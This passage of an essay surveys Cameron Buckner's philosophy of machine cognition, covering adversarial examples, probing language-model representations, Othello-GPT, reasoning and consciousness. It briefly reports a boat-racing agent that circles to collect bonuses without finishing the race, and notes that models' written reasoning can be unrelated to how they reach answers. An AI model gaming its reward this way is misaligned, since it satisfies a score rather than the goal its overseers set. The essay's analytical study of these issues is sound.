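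Povinelli could answer that competence concerns what a creature can do, and that people can reason explicitly about other minds even if they rarely do. Buckner agrees that this is a good reason to study the ability. But it doesn't justify reserving the term "theory of mind" for explicit reasoning, because that definition would exclude most of what people do when they understand each other.

Buckner's remedy is a rule he calls Hume's Dictum, after Hume's advice to explain a mental operation the same way in people and animals if both have it. Under this rule, researchers who doubt an animal's success should apply the same doubts to a human's. Buckner intends the rule to work alongside Morgan's Canon, a maxim against crediting animals with higher mental processes when lower ones would explain their behavior.

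### Applying the rule to networks

In his paper on machines, Buckner uses the rule to answer four criticisms of deep learning: that networks need too much data, that nobody can interpret them, that they exploit flaws in their rewards, and that slightly altered images fool them.

Critics complain that neural networks need far more data than people do. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, whereas Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner thinks we usually undercount human experience. Ten minutes with a new toy looks like a single example, but human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain then replays the experience during sleep, so he puts the total in the tens of thousands. This correction is fair, but it closes less of the gap than it seems to, because thousands of views of one toy teach a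 child little about other toys. In Go, the program still played at least 2,000 games for each of Lee's.

Buckner cites experiments on "choice blindness" when discussing interpretability. Researchers ask people to choose between options, distract them, and then hand them an option they did not choose. Most people readily explain why they chose it, often without noticing the switch. People can therefore invent explanations after the fact, so opaque decisions do not make networks unlike us. Buckner accepts that there may still be good reasons to demand more openness from a machine than from a person.

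### Adversarial examples

Doctored pictures that fool image networks are one kind of adversarial example, an input designed to make a network make a mistake. In the best-known case, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence after an imperceptible change to the pixels.

An image that fools one network often fools others with different designs and training images, and even gets the same wrong label from them. Many researchers first thought such networks had learned noise, meaning accidental patterns in one set of training images, but noise can't easily explain these shared errors.

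In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the networks were responding to real patterns. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so that the sign of f(x) tends to match the label. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image. A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary images, but a small change to the image can reverse the sign of f(x).

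To test the idea, they imperceptibly altered a picture of a dog, for example, until a trained network classified it as a cat, and then changed its label to "cat". They did the same with the rest of the training set, so that to a person it looked like a collection of mislabelled pictures. They trained new networks on this collection and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. In one version they picked the new labels at random. In another they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat", so that a network relying on visible features would get the test wrong.

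| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score about 10 per cent. The fixed-rule result is more convincing because visible features point to the wrong answer under that rule, whereas Gabriel Goh found that they can leak slightly into the random version and account for a little of its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the robust features, and networks trained on it in the ordinary way were much harder to fool.

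In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects these results with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green before a certain future date or blue after it. Goodman asked why we should expect later emeralds to be green and not grue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution made us notice similarities that were useful to our ancestors. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust the features we notice, but not to think they are the only useful ones. When a network misclassifies an altered image, it may be using a feature that people cannot see but that does predict the label.

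He doesn't conclude that scientists should trust all such features, because some may be artefacts, patterns that help with prediction but come partly from the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light is, though the scene contains no such shape. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through one forest on his cycling route gave him a migraine aura, which predicted the forest perfectly but wasn't a feature of it.

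He suggests identifying artefacts by finding out which design choices produce a feature and whether very different learning methods also detect it. Researchers can also intervene on the feature to see whether anything else changes. Migraine medicine, for instance, does not change the trees.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make them less alien than Buckner feared. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether a network can learn good general representations of images from these features alone, and concludes that they are not useful in this stricter sense. If the features help only with the kind of labelling task they came from, they look more like artefacts by Buckner's own test, which is to compare methods.

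Some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, citing examples that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of weights. The 2019 explanation therefore covers only some adversarial examples.

Even where this defence applies, it creates a difficulty for Buckner. A network that uses features people can't see may not be making a stupid mistake, but it isn't seeing the way people do either. A stronger defence therefore weakens the case that the network shows how human vision works.

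A 2019 study by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone gives Buckner better evidence of similarity between networks and people. They asked people to guess which label a computer would choose for adversarial images, many of which were meaningless patterns. People did well above chance on most of the images. Buckner infers that networks may capture what an image looks like to us, but cannot yet separate that from what we think it is. The networks also had to pick a label from a list, whereas a person can normally say that none fits.

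### When the double standard favours machines

A comparison can also be unfair in the network's favour. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that IQ tests and medical licensing exams may measure something different in AI systems than in people, because AI systems can memorise answers, retrieve near matches or exploit shortcuts. If a question or a close variant was in the training data, a correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning. Hume's Dictum applies here too, because examiners would reject a student's result if they learned that the student had seen the exam beforehand.

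For a similar reason, matching human accuracy is weak evidence of human-like vision. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who think there is remarkably little evidence that networks recognise objects as people do. They call for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. Comparing accuracy is not a severe test of this claim, because networks can also classify pictures correctly using features that people can't see.

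The same caution applies to errors that networks share with people. One network learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect bonuses, without finishing the race. Buckner compares it with people who spent twelve hours in the game *Fallout 4* building and dismantling copper statues for small rewards. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game, so he thinks the boat's behaviour doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. But we have plenty of other evidence that the players know what a game is for, and none that the network does. Similar behaviour can come from a person exploiting a loophole and from a system that has learned only how to raise a score. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024) cites Buckner's own warning that replacing one bias with another does not make a comparison impartial.

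His rule excuses an error if people make the same one under the same conditions, or if the network lacked something that people had in the test, such as relevant practice or the option of rejecting every answer. It doesn't excuse a model of human vision for labelling the altered photograph a gibbon, because people still see a panda. It also doesn't cover failures to combine known ideas in new ways, to transfer a strategy to a very different task, or to distinguish causes from correlations. Buckner leaves those as open empirical questions. Excusing an error only removes a reason to deny that the network has the competence. To show that the network has it, researchers need other evidence, such as success on problems it could not have memorised or an account of how it reaches its answers.

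## What language models understand

Buckner's main work on language models is with Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. Together they wrote a two-part introduction from 2024 and a survey from 2026. These papers review a large literature, so Buckner does not necessarily accept every argument in them. Two of the theories they mention are his own: one about what mental states represent, and one about the minimum requirements for inference.

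In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) ask about semantic competence, the ability to use and interpret the meanings of words. They avoid the word "understanding" because researchers disagree about what it covers. Semantic competence includes an inferential ability to relate words to each other, as in giving a definition or drawing a conclusion, and a referential ability to connect words with things, as when someone fetches a hammer on request. A model might be good at one and poor at the other.

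### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner argue that critics often commit a "redescription fallacy" by concluding that a language model can't reason or grasp meaning because it only predicts the next word. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony. To rule out an ability, a critic has to show that a system of this kind could not have it.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) find two mistakes in the argument. It leaves out the further training models receive after learning to predict text, and it treats the goal of training as a full description of what training produced. A system can continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 by memorising it, but a system that has to continue many such series will do better if it learns what prime numbers are.

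However, language models may only be memorising. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. In 2024 Millière and Buckner took as their null hypothesis that language models work like Blockhead, an explanation to assume until evidence rules it out. In the second part of their introduction (2024), they describe a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap round as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. With more training it developed a general method, which turns each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations. Its score on new sums jumped once training had removed the memorised answers.

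This refutes the claim that such networks can only memorise, but studying a network trained on one kind of sum reveals little about how a large language model answers a given question. The 2026 survey also considers a subtler sceptic, who grants that models produce new text but thinks they succeed mainly on problems close to their training examples. Pointing out the redescription fallacy doesn't answer this sceptic, because the sceptic relies on evidence about trained models.

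### Meaning and reference

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and text contains only the expressions. Stevan Harnad described a related "grounding problem" in 1990. In his example, someone who tried to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language would go from one unknown word to another without ever reaching the things the words stand for.

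One reply draws on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's theories of reference. On these theories, a name refers to a person because a chain of use leads back to the occasion when someone first gave the name. A speaker can know almost nothing about the person and still refer to them. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models can join such chains because the people they learned their words from already belonged to those chains.

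But Kripke's speaker has to intend to use the name as others do, and it is unclear whether models intend anything. Some philosophers answer that a model's design can take the place of this intention, or that Kripke's requirement is too strong. Lederman and Mahowald raise the harder case of names that models invent for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just made from typed characters. These names have no earlier human use from which to inherit reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest crediting a model with intentions if that best explains its behaviour, but this brings back the mental states that inheritance was supposed to make unnecessary. Inherited reference is also a weak sign of competence, because the words in a printed encyclopedia refer to things without the encyclopedia understanding them.

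Piantadosi and Hill reply differently, pointing out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful without having clear referents. On their view, a word gets its meaning from its role in a web of related concepts, and text is full of evidence about such roles. This is a better argument for competence, since a model has to track these relations to define and paraphrase words as well as it does. But if every relation matters, learning one new fact about whales changes the meaning of "whale" and of everything connected with it. Block, who helped develop this theory of meaning, also required the web to link perception with action, and a text-only model has neither in any ordinary sense. The argument therefore supports the claim that models have inferential competence but leaves their referential competence in doubt.

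In 2024 Millière and Buckner also concluded that models lack the stable viewpoint needed to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, since a user can easily get a chatbot to take back what it has just said. For example, if a model writes about a retiring chief executive, "She left the company in a strong position," either the company or the executive may be the one in a strong position. A human author would normally have meant one of them. The 2026 survey doesn't repeat that conclusion, and it cites newer work by Attah, who argues that a model's architecture could support communicative intentions.

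### Finding a representation

Researchers can also look inside a model for states that represent something. Millière and Buckner use grammatical number as an example. An internal state that represents the subject as plural helps a model continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are".

Researchers start by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads from the model's internal state whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe also works on new sentences, the state carries that information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word the letters spelled from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

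The next step is to remove the information and see whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong. Suppose the state is a list of numbers h, and the probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, written w · h. A positive score means plural. If the list of weights w has length 1, this formula sets the score to zero and leaves alone everything the probe ignores:

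new h = h − (w · h) w

Subtracting twice as much turns plural into singular. For a made-up state of two numbers, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the results are:

| Step | State | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 2 (plural) |
| Number removed | 0.8, −0.6 | 0 |
| Shifted to singular | −0.4, −2.2 | −2 (singular) |

Real models' internal states are far larger, and researchers may have to repeat the removal with new probes until none can recover the information. When Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model in 2022, it got worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information.

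Researchers can then test what caused a mistake. Suppose a model follows "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and the probe classifies its internal state as plural. If shifting the state to singular makes the model produce "is", the plural state probably caused the error. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's subject-verb agreement by changing internal states that a probe had identified.

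But perhaps the state represents whether there is a plural noun near the verb. In that case it was accurate, because "cabinets" is plural, and the model used it wrongly. The interventions alone don't rule this out. To say that the state misrepresents the subject, we need a reason to think it is supposed to track the subject. In 2024 Millière and Buckner listed the capacity to misrepresent as one of three criteria for representation, together with carrying information and influencing behaviour. By 2026 they had kept the other two as conditions, and they said that a separate theory has to supply the standard of correctness.

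### What makes a representation wrong

On most such theories, a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to track. Training on prediction favours states that track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, because these lead to better predictions. It is less clear that such training favours states that track the world outside the text. Mollo and Millière argue that later training can favour such states, because people rate a model's answers partly for factual accuracy. If they are right, a model can represent the world without a camera or a body. However, raters can reward only what seems accurate to them, so a model's training history may not determine whether a state tracks the truth or what raters believe.

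Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that theories of content based on the past often run into this kind of trouble. His main example is Fred Dretske's theory. Suppose a bird learns to catch flies. If its internal state must always coincide with flies during learning, the theory leaves no room for the many mistakes learners make. If a looser connection is enough, the state also coincides with prey in general and with small, dark, moving specks, and the theory gives no good way to decide which of these the state represents.

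Buckner's own theory defines a state's content by likely future learning. The content is whatever the state is likely to indicate better, if it changes at all, as the creature corrects its errors in its environment. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past gives little reason to say that her concept excluded tigers. Buckner says the concept already meant cat, because learning would make it a better indicator of cats. A frog that never learns to stop snapping at pellets has no content of this kind.

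Buckner argues that the creature only has to compare what it expects with what it senses, so it doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. If it mistakes a decoy for a duck, it will expect quacking, and when it hears none, it has a reason to revise its judgment.

He also applies the theory to his raven study. The birds learned to use a peephole to find and steal food that an experimenter had hidden. Later, when they hid their own food near an open peephole and heard recordings of another raven, they guarded it as if a rival were watching, though they could see no other bird. Buckner concludes that they represent seeing itself, not just the direction of a gaze, because they could add a new cue that involved no visible gaze.

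The theory gives mixed results for language models. Training on prediction fits it well, since the error comes from comparing a guess with the next word. But this training makes the model better at predicting text, so it may determine only contents about text. Human ratings connect the model to the world, but they come from outside it, and Buckner rejects external correction as a basis for content because the corrector would be doing what the theory has to explain. This makes Mollo and Millière's argument hard to combine with his theory. A model's weights also normally stay fixed after training, so in that respect it resembles the frog, unless corrections within a conversation count as its own.

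### Othello-GPT

The best evidence that a transformer can represent more than sequences of text comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. Unlike AlphaZero, it was not given the rules or the board. It learned to continue games with legal moves, and probes could read the state of the board from its internal activity. Nanda and colleagues then found that it represents pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. When they changed its internal state so that an empty square counted as occupied, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

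In 2024 Millière and Buckner took this as tentative evidence that transformers can acquire world models, which are internal states that mirror the structure of a domain and guide the system's behaviour in it. Later research suggested that Othello-GPT has no single consistent procedure for working out the board. It seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict, and to combine their results into a prediction that is usually right. Millière and Buckner now say that it appears to have a world model in a minimal sense, but may not meet a stricter standard requiring global coherence. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves to find a winning line, although a transformer trained on chess does look several moves ahead.

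The later finding is consistent with the earlier one, because changing the internal board still changes the moves, however the network arrived at that board. But a collection of local rules is likely to fail in unusual positions, where a single general procedure would not.

### What counts as reasoning

Paul Boghossian holds that someone who draws an inference must take the premises to support the conclusion. If this requires beliefs, and language models have none, then models can't reason, however good their answers are. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, defend a weaker requirement. They think the core of inference is a transition between language-like representations, guided by rules built into the mind's architecture, and that such a transition is enough for implicitly taking the premises to support the conclusion. Melis, in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy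 and Comparative Psychology*, also defends an unreflective form of taking, and treats inference in both people and animals as a way to reach an accurate and coherent view of the world.

In 2019 Buckner proposed an even lower minimum standard for inference. Animals without language can meet it by judging a new situation by its similarity to familiar ones, and their representations can be more like maps than sentences. Millière and Buckner say that a language model would meet this standard if its internal steps followed general procedures that were sensitive to a problem's structure, but not if it only retrieved memorised answers.

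Wu and colleagues found such a procedure in a transformer trained on simple programs, where one variable takes its value from another, as in a = 7, b = a, c = b. The network first relied on shallow shortcuts, but later learned to trace the chain the same way whatever the variables and values were. The evidence from models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. Kim and colleagues found a general mechanism for syllogisms, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the two conflict.

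Many people similarly accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models, which were also less confident on problems that take people longer. By Hume's Dictum, critics can't use these errors to deny that models reason unless they also deny that people reason. But models learn from text written by people with this bias, so the shared bias is weak evidence that models and people reason by the same process.

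Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, which lets them solve problems with too many successive steps for a single pass through the network. Millière and Buckner report evidence from Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues that the validity of these written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct. Models can even do better after training on steps that are invalid or nonsensical. Writing out steps can therefore help a model without reliably showing how it reached its answer.

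### Hard proofs and easy questions

Millière and Buckner observe that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems, including competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs, can still fail on altered trick questions, such as variations on whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. These questions are "counterfactual tasks", small variations on a problem that people handle easily but that make a model's performance collapse. Millière and Buckner describe a similar case from 2023. Kosinski found that OpenAI's GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on tests of recognising another person's false belief. Ullman then made minor changes to the tests, which still required working out the false belief, and performance fell significantly.

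Sceptics take such failures as a sign that models have memorised patterns tied to particular content. Someone who understands why the two kilograms weigh the same should get the question right however it is worded. But a wrong answer can also have a cause unrelated to reasoning. GPT-3 processes the number 940 as one unit but splits 941 into 9 and 41, and Millière and Buckner think this explains much of why language models can struggle with arithmetic. The survey's examples of failure also come from studies published in 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about newer models.

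In 2024 Millière and Buckner suggested that such inconsistency arises partly because language models lack the separate modules for memory, imagination, reflection and planning that keep human thought consistent. This explanation applies the DoGMA to language models, and the 2026 survey leaves it out. Failures on altered questions are compatible with this explanation, but also with a model that relies on many local rules, as Othello-GPT seems to.

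### Agency and consciousness

Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Millière and Buckner think many systems built around language models arguably qualify. Butlin says desires also require, among other things, a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, and most of these systems get their goals from designers. Millière and Buckner conclude that they are closer to passive tools than to actors that take initiative. "Passive tool" describes a chatbot better than it describes an agent that works through a long task with outside tools.

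Millière and Buckner mostly report the views of others on consciousness. They see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious, although 67 per cent of US adults in one survey attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. A model's reports of experience are weak evidence of consciousness, because imitating human writing would produce them anyway. Some philosophers think that consciousness depends on the processes of living bodies. Others think the right computations would be enough, but that current models lack features required by leading theories, such as feedback loops inside the network and a "global workspace" that integrates information from different modules. Engineers could probably add such features, so their absence is evidence only against consciousness in current designs. Whether current models lack feedback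 loops also depends on what counts as a loop, since a model takes in each word it has just written.

In *What Language Models Don't Do For Us*, a blog post from June 2026, Carchidi complains that the survey opens with Descartes and then neglects his view. Descartes thought no machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it, and Millière and Buckner say language models appear to challenge this. The complaint is fair. Millière and Buckner argue elsewhere that behaviour alone can't establish what a system is capable of, so they needed to say what follows when a machine passes a behavioural test.

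Carchidi also objects to researchers who treat the success of language models as an explanation of how children learn language. Millière and Buckner are more cautious, saying that the models cast doubt on the claim that nobody could learn grammar from data alone. But because the models train on vastly more words than any child encounters, they say, the models do not directly challenge the argument that children hear too little language to learn grammar without innate help. Models trained on less text make a better test of that argument. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers trained models on a small body of text that included children's books and speech addressed to children. Millière and Buckner report that, on a standard test of grammar, the winners beat models trained on trillions of words. They call the result tentative, and these models still learned from text, without the sights, sounds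 and conversation that a child has.
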